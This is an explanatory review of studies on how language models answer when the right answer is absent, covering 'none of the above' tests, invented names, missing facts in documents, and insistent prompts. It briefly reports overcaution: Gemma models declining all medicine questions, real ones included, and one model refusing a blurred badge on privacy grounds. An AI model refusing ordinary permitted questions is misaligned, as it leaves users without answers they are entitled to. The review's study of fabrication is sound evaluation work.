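*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the option. It uses MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge in which 352 of the 14,042 questions already had "none of the above" among their four options. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier replaced the right answer with that phrase throughout MMLU, but the change makes many questions unfair. For example, one question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but without that option, "an embryo"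 becomes a reasonable choice because it is the stage just before.

Tam and colleagues therefore kept only questions with a single exact answer and options that do not form a sequence. On average, 73% of the questions in a science or technology subject qualified, compared with 50% in a social science. GPT-4o sorted the questions, and the researchers checked 200 of its decisions by hand, reporting 72.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and can't exceed the raw agreement, so at least one of these figures is wrong, and the quality of the sorting is uncertain.

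Each model answered three versions of the questions: the original, one with the phrase in place of the right option, and one with the phrase in place of a random wrong option. All prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| | Original | Phrase is the right answer | Phrase is a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4% | 59.2% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.0% | 38.4% | 82.1% |
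| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.9% | 40.5% | 66.1% |
| Average of 28 models | 73.8% | 35.0% | 67.4% |

When "none of the above" was the right answer, scores fell by 39 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 50 points for 20 of the 28 models. Six models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. Two of those six had scored no better than about 27% on the original questions, so they may have struggled with the test itself. But Claude 3 Haiku had answered most of the original questions correctly and still scored below chance, which means it favoured the wrong options.

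The fall was smallest in mathematics (18% for college and 20% for high-school mathematics) and largest in business ethics (66%). The abstract gives smaller figures, including 48% for business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem before comparing it with the options, while an ethics question requires comparing the options with each other.

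Removing the right answer also changed the ranking of the models. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from 13th to 23rd, while Qwen2.5 3B, which is much smaller than most of the models above it, rose from 17th to 11th. Across all the models, the original scores correlated at 0.87 with the scores when "none of the above" was the right answer, and at 0.98 with the scores when it was a wrong one.

As a further control, Tam and colleagues added "all of the above" as a fifth option. The new scores correlated with the originals at 0.99, so adding a stock phrase does not disturb the ranking. But "all of the above" was never the right answer, so this control is comparable only to questions where "none of the above" is a wrong option. Testing whether models fail on "none" in particular would also require questions where "all of the above" is correct.

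The altered test still ranked the models consistently. Its reliability, measured with a version of Cronbach's alpha for right-or-wrong items, was between 0.93 and 0.96 in each of the four subject groups. High values are easy to get when the models range from about a billion to 671 billion parameters, so a set of equally capable models would be a harder test of its reliability.

### Students lose marks too

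Tam and colleagues point out that students also do worse when "none of the above" is the correct answer. In a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, the average score fell from 61% to 42%. This drop of 19 percentage points is about half the models' average drop, though the questions were different. Rich and Johanson found that the phrase did not make students' tests less reliable, with a reliability of 0.83 for items without it and 0.87 for items with it.

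Teachers also worry that a student can reach "none of the above" by ruling out every listed option without knowing the right answer, and the same applies to models. In the metals example, someone who knows that iron, copper and tin are solid at room temperature can correctly choose "none of the above" without having heard of mercury. Choosing it therefore shows that a respondent can reject the listed options, which is less than the original question tested.

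### Medical questions

Two studies of medical questions treat the fall in score as a test of reasoning. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the replacement was correct, and 68 questions passed. Making the same change by program without this check could leave many questions with a wrong answer marked as correct.

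All six models got fewer of the 68 questions right. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right answers to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before replying. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25, but the article's text and table differ on which model lost how many. The published confidence intervals also look wrong, because their limits are all multiples of 1/74, as if they were calculated from 74 questions. This doesn't matter for the large losses, but DeepSeek-R1's loss of six questions is much less certain.

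*A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (Wang, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) used 100 questions about the physics of radiation treatment. Five models scored above 80% on the original questions, about as well as medical physicists. When the researchers replaced the right option with "None of the above" on every question, all five did much worse. The researchers didn't give this version to people, who would soon have noticed that the answer was always the same. The models saw one question at a time, so they couldn't have noticed the pattern.

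Changing the prompt recovered some of the loss. When Wang and colleagues asked for an explanation and a step-by-step solution before the answer, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the 17 mathematical questions rose from 24% to 68%. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved overall, while o1-preview and GPT-4o changed by only about one point. Step-by-step reasoning does not fully solve the problem, since the models that Bedi and colleagues and Tam and colleagues tested also used it.

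### What the lost points mean

Researchers draw different conclusions from these drops. Bedi and colleagues argue that the replacement leaves the clinical reasoning unchanged, so a model that reasons should do equally well, and a drop suggests that it was matching familiar patterns. They cite a 2025 paper by Salido, Gonzalo and Marco that proposes the replacement as a general way to distinguish reasoning from memorization. Wang and colleagues also think that the change disrupts pattern recognition. Tam and colleagues instead infer that models cannot evaluate all the options and reject them.

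The students' results weaken the argument that a drop in score shows pattern matching. Their average fell by almost 20 points, and few people would conclude from this that they had memorized the exam. Rejecting every option is a different task from recognising the right one, and it may be harder even for respondents who reason.

A fall has at least three possible causes, and more than one may apply. The model may be too ready to answer, accepting any option that seems good enough, such as the least incorrect one. It may avoid the phrase "none of the above", perhaps because the phrase is usually wrong in the exam questions it learned from. Or it may rely on recognising a familiar answer and guess when that answer is removed.

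The most common control replaces a wrong option with "none of the above". It can't separate these three causes, because a model affected by any of them would still pick the right option when it is there. It does rule out the idea that the phrase confuses models wherever it appears, since the average score in Tam and colleagues' test fell by only six points under this control.

If models are avoiding only the phrase "none of the above", they should stop avoiding the option when it is worded differently. Tam and colleagues tested four wordings on three models, and the table gives the scores when each wording was the correct answer.

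| Wording | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 32.3% | 31.7% | 47.6% |
| None of the options given is correct | 25.6% | 35.8% | 49.4% |
| No valid options | 21.6% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Answer not found | 13.4% | 22.4% | 37.6% |

Wording clearly matters, but no alternative came close to removing the loss, and Llama did best with the standard phrase. So that particular phrase explains little of the loss. The models might still avoid any option that declines to answer, however it is worded. A better test would let models decline in their own words. The no-hint condition of *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* did this, and Claude 3 Opus did better there than with "none-of-them" in the list.

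A researcher could test for familiarity by rewording the right option and leaving it in the list. A model that relies on recognising stock answers should then lose points, whereas scores should change little if either of the other two causes is responsible. None of these studies reports such a test. Wang and colleagues shuffled the options in case the models had seen their published exam, but shuffling doesn't change the wording of the right answer.

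One result suggests that familiarity with the test data can help a model notice a missing answer. The bank category names use underscores, as in "lost_or_stolen_card". When the researchers changed the underscores to hyphens and deleted the right category, Llama 3 still wrote names with underscores, so it had probably seen the data in training. A model that remembers the missing label can supply it, which counted as a correct reply in the no-hint condition.

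The data from Tam and colleagues fit well with too much readiness to answer. Signal detection theory needs the rate at which models chose the phrase when it was wrong, which they do not report, but their averages set limits. A model with the average scores would have a false answer rate of at most 65%. If it wrongly chose the phrase on 10% of the present-answer items, d′ would be about 0.90 and c about −0.83. If every error on those items were a choice of the phrase, which is the extreme case, d′ would be 0.07 and c −0.42. The model leans towards picking a listed option in both cases, but its ability to tell whether the answer is present could be anywhere from almost none to moderate. A negative c is also consistent with avoidance of the phrase, since that too would make a model decline too rarely.

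Training results suggest the same tendency. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on examples in which "none of the above" was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. With their more effective method, the model's score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the phrase was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Both changes could occur simply because the model became more willing to choose the phrase. If it had at first wrongly chosen the phrase on 3% of the questions whose correct answer was listed, an increase in willingness large enough to explain the gain would raise that to about 13%. The same pattern appeared on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in the training. The model may therefore have learned to choose the phrase more often without getting better at recognizing when it is right.

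The models in these studies date from early 2025 or before. The 2026 results from *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* and from Kim and Jung suggest that newer models still make the error, but neither study repeats Tam and colleagues' comparison, so they do not show how much the loss has shrunk.

### Recognising words from a list

Old/new recognition tests don't use the phrase "none of the above", because "new" is an ordinary answer that also lets the participant decline. One version, the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task, provokes false memories. The participant studies a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" that leaves out the word it most strongly suggests, "sleep". That missing word is called the *critical lure*, and it works like a very tempting filler.

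de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six open models 12 such lists and then asked about 168 words, one message at a time, using 30 variations of the prompt. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 eight lists. The table shows how often the models wrongly called a word old.

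| | Other unseen words | Critical lures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | 11.4% |

All seven models recognised at least 98% of the words they had seen. Gemma 2 9B showed a mild form of the human pattern because the only unseen words it accepted were those the lists suggested. Qwen2 7B accepted nearly a third of all unseen words, related or not, which suggests a general bias towards answering "old". People accept about 70% of the lures from the lists that de Langis and colleagues used. Cao and colleagues call GPT-4.1's result highly consistent with human false memory, but its rate is far lower, and the eight lists contain only eight lures. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B rejected every lure in the same test.

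The comparison with people is loose because the lists stay in the model's conversation, while a person has to remember them. For a model, the task is closer to checking whether a document contains a word.

GPT-4.1 made many more errors when Cao and colleagues asked about pairs. The model was given a long list that paired made-up names of objects and places, then had to identify which test pairs had appeared in it. The new pairs combined an object and a place that had both appeared, but not together. The model accepted 16.9% of the new pairs when each name occurred in only one listed pair, and 52.5% when each occurred in 20. It recognised at least 97% of the listed pairs in both cases.

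With the earlier formulas, these rates give a d′ that falls from 2.84 to 2.19 and a c that falls from −0.46 to −1.16. The value of c fell because its zero point rose with the model's average evidence, as it does when fillers become more tempting, while the model's threshold stayed the same. Cao and colleagues measured this evidence directly, as the log odds the model gave to "old" over "new". The average rose from about −4.7 to 0 for new combinations and from 6.6 to 8.3 for genuine pairs, but the threshold stayed at zero throughout.

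False alarms also increased as the test went on. Each run showed the model 1,960 pairs in one conversation, and the share of new combinations it accepted rose from 12.7% near the start to 64.9% near the end. The model's previous reply had almost no effect on its next one, so simple repetition does not explain the rise. de Langis and colleagues found no such increase over their 168 messages, so a short test in one conversation may avoid this problem.

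## Open questions about things that do not exist or are not in the document

An open question offers no options, so a model can give a false answer only by making it up, whereas in a multiple-choice test the tester writes the wrong answers. The model can also object in its own words, so the need to follow a format explains little of why it answers falsely. Most of the pressure to answer comes from the question, which may assume that the thing exists or that the document mentions it.

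Free-form replies are harder to score because someone has to decide whether each one asserts anything. Three made-up replies to a question about the melting point of tarvenium, the invented metal, show the difficulty. "Tarvenium melts at 1,240 °C" is clearly a false answer, and "I don't know of a metal with that name" clearly declines to answer. "Tarvenium has no single melting point, because that depends on the alloy" is harder to classify because it gives no temperature but treats the metal as real.

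Two tests of invented names, both graded by a language model, would probably score that last reply differently. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues told the grader to decide whether a reply shows a belief that the thing exists, so this one would count as a false answer. In PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen count such replies as abstentions, along with replies that split the name into parts and guess at a meaning.

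Real replies can be just as awkward to classify. Jung and Gonen asked models where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, an event they had made up. Gemma 3 12B gave a plainly false answer, placing it in North Tarrytown, New York. Mistral 7B replied that no such aviation incident was widely known, but then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

Both teams compared their graders with people. Bang and colleagues report 94.8% agreement. On 120 replies, Jung and Gonen found that their grader agreed with four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Small grading errors still matter for good models. If *t* is a model's true false answer rate, *m* the share of its false answers that the grader misses, and *f* the share of its declines that the grader takes for answers, then

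measured rate = *t* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*) × *f*

With *m* and *f* both at 5%, a true rate of 80% would be measured as 77%, but a true rate of 2% would be measured as almost 7%. Differences between models that rarely give false answers may therefore come partly from the grader's errors.

### How to make up a name

An invented name has to sound real, or a model could reject it just because it sounds odd. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, Bang and colleagues made 8,000 new names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", by swapping words between real ones. For businesses, events and products, they used language models to generate 1,950 names. Models often identify names they generated themselves as fictional, so two models proposed names and a third combined them, with three models rotating through the roles.

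Jung and Gonen used no language model to make names, which makes it cheap to produce them in large numbers. They built 36,901 technical terms by replacing half the words of a real term with other real words or with blends. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and put it in place of "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". They also made 25,510 names of events, works and places by joining a common pattern to a rarer word or phrase, as in "Battle for" and "Wagner". (The paper's text gives 25,890 of these, but only the lower figure fits its total of 62,411.)

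Some of the invented names are joined awkwardly, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital", and a model might decline to answer for that reason. Two people rated a sample of the names for specificity on a scale from 1 to 5. Invented names of events, works and places averaged 2.6, while rare real ones averaged 3.6. For technical terms, the raters found no significant difference in plausibility between invented and real ones, but they agreed with each other on plausibility barely more than chance, so this check shows little.

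### Checking that nothing bears the name

Bang and colleagues checked their swapped names against the databases that had supplied the words, one with over 145,000 records of living things and another with about 250,000 medicines. They searched the web for the brainstormed names and dropped any they found.

Jung and Gonen searched Dolma, a huge text collection, for each name in four styles of capitalisation and kept only names with no exact match. Dolma contains nothing later than 2023, so a term coined since then would pass this check. The larger problem is that a phrase can be absent from Dolma and still mean something. For example, one of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis", but levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin. Explaining the phrase as a skin inflammation caused by levamisole is therefore sensible, yet the grader might still mark that answer as false. The term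 "entermolecule chemistry" avoids this problem because "entermolecule" is not a word.

### False answers about swapped and brainstormed names

Bang and colleagues asked 13 models for information about each name, using ten phrasings such as "Can you describe" followed by the name. The table gives the percentage of names that a model accepted as real, according to the grader.

| Model | Swapped names | Brainstormed names |
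|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.7 | 21.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5 | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 14.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.1 | 10.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 90.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7 | 78.0 |

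Every model accepted more of the swapped names than of the brainstormed ones, although one passage in the paper contradicts this. Vast numbers of real species are rarely written about, so a Latin name that is unfamiliar to a model is quite likely to be real. The brainstormed names include scientific discoveries and natural disasters, which would probably be familiar to a model if they were real.

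The models rank fairly similarly on the two sets of names, with 62 of the 78 possible pairs of models in the same order. The exceptions are large, though. Claude 3 Haiku had the third-highest rate on swapped names and the fourth-lowest on brainstormed ones. Bang and colleagues note that Claude models often hedged while still treating the invented thing as real. In one example, a Claude model described the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that it could not confidently say more. Giving credit for such hedges would lower Claude's rates.

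Gemma's rates also make the models look better than they are, because the models decline to give information about any medicine, real or invented. Medicines made up a quarter of the swapped names. If Gemma 2 9B declined all of them, it must have accepted about 78% of the invented animals, plants and bacteria to reach its average of 58.7%. Testing real medicines too would have revealed this over-declining.

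### What the question takes for granted

Carefully chosen questions can separate two errors, believing that an invented thing exists and going along with a question that presupposes it. Jung and Gonen asked four kinds of question about each name: whether the thing exists, what it means or refers to, when it happened or began, and where. All but the first presuppose that the thing is real. The table gives the percentage of false answers on a sample of 1,200 invented events, works and places.

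| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4 | 16 | 12 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 48 | 20 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 34 | 37 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 15 | 67 | 48 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low effort) | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
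| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it replies, said that only 5% of the invented things existed when asked, yet it gave a location for 80% of them. Failure to recognize doubtful names is therefore a poor explanation for most of these false answers. This comparison is close to the follow-up check that the forced-choice studies lacked.

The pattern does not hold for every model. Llama 3.1 8B accepted more things when asked directly whether they existed than when asked for a date. Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar rates on all four questions about events, works and places, but on technical terms its rate was 3% when asked whether the term existed and 35% when asked what it meant. A model's average false answer rate therefore depends heavily on which questions the tester includes.

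Jung and Gonen also report that GPT-OSS gave fewer false answers at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. When asked where a technical term came from, for example, its rate of false answers fell from 73% to 44%. But at medium effort, only about a quarter of its replies to those questions finished before reaching the length limit, and the 44% covers only these. The rate over all the questions could be anywhere from 11% to 86%, depending on how the unfinished replies would have ended, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether more reasoning helps.

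Larger models did not consistently do better. In the Qwen 3 family, false answers generally fell as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. The 14-billion model answered 16% of questions about where an invented event, work or place was, while the 32-billion model answered 43%. Llama 3 70B also did worse than Llama 3 8B, and Llama 3.1 70B did worse than Llama 3.1 8B on Bang and colleagues' names. But Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rate of false answers among the 13 models in that test.

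Specialist training gave mixed results too. On invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma gave false answers to 47% of the questions, compared with 90% for the general model of the same size. BioMistral did worse than its general counterpart (76% against 67%), and so did SaulLM on invented legal terms (90% against 64%).

### Invented and rare things

Jung and Gonen tested whether models treat obscure real things much as they treat invented ones. They added real concepts that appear at most 15 times in Dolma and others that appear at least 500 times, then compared how often eight models declined to answer questions about each kind, across four question types and two sets of names. The rates for invented things correlated more strongly with those for rare things (0.76) than with those for common things (0.32).

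The 64 points behind each correlation come from only eight models, so they are far from independent. Still, the result fits the idea that models respond more to whether a name is familiar than to whether it exists. Jung and Gonen present the result as good news, because invented names could then stand in for rare real ones, for which answers are hard to check. It is also a warning for anyone who wants a model to be useful on obscure subjects, because a model that becomes more cautious about unfamiliar names will probably decline more questions about real ones too.

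### Facts left out of a document

A tester can more easily establish that an answer is missing from a supplied document, since they can read all of it. Testers have also asked about objects that a picture does not show. Using real texts still takes a lot of work. When a language model writes questions meant to be unanswerable from a text, the text often answers them, and some are two questions joined together. A person has to read the text and check every question, including the answerable ones that serve as a control.

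*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) describes a method called RIKER that avoids most of this work by writing the documents last. A program first fills a database with made-up facts. For a set of leases, these would include the landlords, tenants, rents and dates, and which clauses each lease contains and lacks. The program then turns the database into documents by filling in templates of varying style and order. The same landlord can hold several leases, as in a real company's files. Because every fact in the documents came from the database, it provides an exact record of what they contain and leave out. The program can also generate a fresh set whenever the old one might have leaked into a model's training data.

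Some absent-answer questions ask about a tenant that does not appear in any lease. An invented example is "What rent does Harlow Freight pay?" Others ask about an existing tenant and lease, but for something the lease does not include, such as a late fee. A program scores the replies against the database, so no language model has to judge them. The program applies the same fixed rule to every model, but it can misread a reply that declines to answer in unusual words.

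In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), Roig applied the method to 35 models that their developers have released for anyone to run. The sets of documents were 32,000 (roughly 24,000 English words), 128,000 or 200,000 tokens long. Each model answered eight times at each of four temperatures. The table gives false answer rates for some of the models, in percent, at the temperature and on the hardware that gave the lowest rate.

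| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4 | 7.4 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6 | 7.2 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8 | 22.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 | 32.2 | not tested |
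| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5 | 56.7 | not tested |

With the shortest documents, the median model gave false answers to about a quarter of the questions the documents did not answer. This rate combines both kinds of question, so it does not show whether models gave false answers more often when asked about a missing tenant or a missing clause.

The lowest figures come from few questions. Most of the published percentages for the shortest documents are multiples of 1/1,008, which fits 126 questions asked eight times each. GLM 4.5's 1.2% would then be 12 false answers, which could all have come from two questions. Repeating each question eight times makes a model's score on those questions steadier, but gives little information about how it would do on others. Choosing the best temperature after seeing the results also makes every model look slightly better than a user should expect.

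### Longer documents

Fabrication usually rises with document length, but Roig's conclusion that it rises steeply holds for only a few models. Of the 26 models that answered at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 gave more false answers with the longer documents, and the median change was an increase of about 4 percentage points. Going from 128,000 to 200,000 tokens added a median of 6 points for the 11 models tested at both lengths. GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 rose by 56 and 36 points, far more than any of the rest.

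No model tested at 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%, but the three models with the lowest rates at 128,000 tokens (GLM 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and MiniMax M2) were not tested at 200,000 because they do not support documents of that length.

GLM 4.6's collapse seems to be partly a failure to retrieve information from long documents. At 200,000 tokens it answered only 58% of the simple questions about facts that were present, compared with 95% at 32,000. But a model that can't find an answer can still report that, and GLM 4.6 usually made one up. Someone who chose it for its results with short documents would not have expected this.

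### Temperature

People who want factual answers often set the temperature to zero. Roig argues against this as a general rule, partly because a higher setting gave the lowest rate of false answers in 48 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware (53%).

That figure compares a temperature of zero with the best of three higher settings, so it doesn't show that higher temperatures help. If temperature made no difference, one of the three higher settings would still come out best about 75% of the time by chance. If false answers rose with temperature in half the models and fell in the other half, the split would be about even, which is close to what happened. The safest reading is that the effect varies by model. It is usually small compared with the differences between models.

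A stronger argument against a temperature of zero is that some models repeated themselves endlessly on long documents, more often at low temperatures. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 failed to finish 2.6% of its replies at a temperature of zero and 0.05% at a temperature of 1.

### Finding facts and resisting false ones

RIKER also includes questions about facts that are in the documents, so it can show whether models that are good at finding real facts are also good at rejecting missing ones. Roig calls the two abilities distinct. For example, with the shortest documents, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 91% and 90% of the simple questions whose answers were in the documents. But GLM 4.5 Air gave false answers to 3% of the questions whose answers were missing, and Llama to 50%.

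A difference in readiness to answer would not be enough to explain the gap between GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B. If only right answers count as hits, as is usual in lineup research, GLM has a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.2 and Llama about 1.3. Llama is also readier to answer, with a response bias (c) of −0.64 compared with GLM's +0.23. The questions are not matched pairs, so these values apply only to this test and may differ on another.

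The paper understates the link between finding facts and avoiding false answers when it calls the two abilities weakly correlated. Across all 35 models, the published scores for finding facts and for giving false answers correlate at about −0.69, so models that found more of the real facts generally made up fewer missing ones. The correlation is almost the same (−0.67) without the seven weakest models, which found fewer than 80% of the facts. About half of the variation in false answers is associated with differences in fact-finding. The other half is large enough that a test without absent-answer questions is a poor guide to how often a particular model gives false answers.

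Some of the remaining variation is associated with the developer. Rates ranged from 27% to 50% for the three Llama 3.1 models and from 1% to 16% for the four GLM models, and did not consistently rise or fall with model size in either family. Roig suggests that the developers whose models did better had trained them specifically to resist such questions. That is plausible, but the study did not examine how any of the models were trained. It was carried out by a single author at a company, and nobody has yet reported an independent replication.

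### Models from 2026

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) tests some newer ones with 204 questions about companies' earnings calls, each placed among many other documents. Each question includes a figure that never came up in the call, such as one for DocuSign's carbon emissions, so the right reply is "not mentioned". GPT-5.5 gave that reply 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 81% and GPT-5.4 mini 33%.

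These results suggest that the error persists in some newer models and has become rare in others, but they don't establish much more. The model labels claims written by the tester, so the test doesn't measure how often it would invent an answer itself. A model that replies "no" because the document does not support the claim gets no credit, while one that replied "not mentioned" to everything would score 100%. The models also received different amounts of text, from 150,000 tokens for one to a million for several others. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it searched a file with tools instead of reading the whole text.

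### Where the rankings agree

Few models appear in more than one of the three main tests. The table gives the average false answer rates, in percent, for those that do. The figures from Roig are the lowest rates with the shortest documents.

| Model | Bang and colleagues, invented names | Jung and Gonen, invented names | Roig, missing from documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 7.3 | 40.0 |
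| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0 | | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9 | | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8 | | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4 | 9.1 | |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.6 | | 25.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | | 10.3 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.1 | 16.5 | |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4 | 33.9 | |

The two tests of invented names rank the four models they share in a fairly similar order. Both put Llama 3.1 8B lowest and Mistral 7B highest, and they differ only on whether Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B comes second. But two random orderings of four models would match at least this closely one time in six.

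The two tests give very different error rates. Qwen2.5 7B accepted 49% of the names in Bang and colleagues' test and gave false answers to 9% of the questions in Jung and Gonen's. The mix of questions explains little of this gap, because Qwen's rate was still only 11% when Jung and Gonen asked only what a thing was, as Bang and colleagues did. The rest of the gap must come from the names, the wording and the grading. A claim that a model "hallucinates 49% of the time" about invented things therefore applies only to one set of names and one grader.

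The models' rankings are less consistent between questions about invented names and questions about facts missing from a document. Bang and colleagues tested five of the same models as Roig, and the rank correlation between their results is only 0.2. Most of the disagreement comes from Qwen2.5 14B, which has the second-highest rate on invented names and the lowest on documents. The four Llama models rank in nearly the same order on both. Llama 3.1 8B also does slightly better than Qwen3 8B on invented names and clearly worse on documents.

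Some disagreement between the two tasks is expected because they make different demands. A model without a search engine can avoid false answers about invented names by declining whatever seems unfamiliar, and Llama 3.1 8B declines often. This strategy doesn't help with a document in which every tenant and landlord is invented and equally unfamiliar. The model has to search the text and conclude that the fact is missing, without substituting one of the dozens of similar facts about other tenants. Llama 3.1 8B found only 67% of the facts that were present, so it may have given some false answers by confusing tenants, for example by reporting another tenant's rent.

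Each kind of test therefore covers a weakness of the other. Invented names show what a model does when it can rely only on memory, but the tester can never be sure that a name is unused. With generated documents, the tester can be certain that the answer is absent and can measure the effect of document length, but these tests measure careful reading more than whether a model recognizes the limits of its memory. It is a separate question whether either rate predicts mistakes in practical work.

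Web search turns many everyday questions about things that may not exist into questions about what the retrieved pages contain. Jung and Gonen noticed that chat services that search the web before replying are often better at declining to describe invented things, probably because the search finds nothing. But when a search for an obscure or invented thing returns pages about something similar, the model has to recognize that the answer isn't in them.

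## What changes the rate of false answers, and how confident they are

A model might give a false answer however the question is asked, or only because of how the tester asked it. Researchers can find out which by keeping the item fixed and varying how insistently they ask for an answer, how they word the question, or what they tell the model about the consequences of a mistake.

### More insistent prompts

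To test insistence, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, built a collection called Ghost-100. Its 600 computer-generated pictures each lack the detail that the question asks about. For example, the writing on a name badge is a blur, or a clock has no hands. Three small open models that accept pictures answered five prompts about each one. For a badge, the prompts were:

1. a yes-or-no question about whether the name is clearly visible
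2. a polite request to attempt to transcribe the name
3. an instruction to transcribe it accurately
4. a statement that the model is required to transcribe it
5. an order to provide it immediately, without refusal, explanation or deviation

People judged whether each reply was a false answer. For all three models, false answers became much more common between the first prompt and the second, but the rate later dropped at the third prompt for Qwen3-VL, at the fourth for Qwen2-VL and at the fifth for MiniCPM-V.

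The jump at the second prompt probably has little to do with insistence. The first prompt asks a different question, and a model can answer "No" to it without refusing anything. Jung and Gonen found a similar gap when they asked whether an invented thing existed and then where it was. In one printed example, a model replied that the time on a clock was not clearly visible, then that it was difficult to determine. At the third and fourth prompts it gave the time as about 10:10, adding that clock advertisements often use this time because it looks symmetrical, and at the fifth it gave the time as 9:07.

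Hong and colleagues suggest that hostile wording triggers a model's safety training, making it refuse. Their published prompts offer little support for this. The fifth prompt is stern but not abusive, and two of the three models gave fewer false answers with an earlier, milder prompt. A refusal also doesn't prove that the model noticed the missing detail. One model refused to give the name on a blurred badge because doing so might compromise privacy, which implies that the name was readable.

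Jiang, Hong and colleagues extended their collection to 800 pictures and tested nine open models in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They added scenes that suggest an object without containing it, such as a speaker at a podium with no microphone. The table gives the false answer rates, in percent, for the five models whose rates at both ends of the scale appear in the paper's text.

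| Model | Mildest prompt | Most insistent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 38.6 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.1 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 21.4 | 37.6 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | about 14 | about 14 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Changing the prompt greatly changed the rate of false answers for three of these models and barely changed it for InternVL2.5. Gemma 4's rate peaked at 13.5% on the third prompt, and it gave only one false answer in 800 on the fifth. But the five models ranked in the same order on the mildest and the most insistent prompts, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. DeepSeek-VL gave about as many false answers to the mildest prompt as Qwen3-VL did to the most insistent. So a model's rate on one prompt is a poor guide to its rate on another, but a ranking of models may carry over better.

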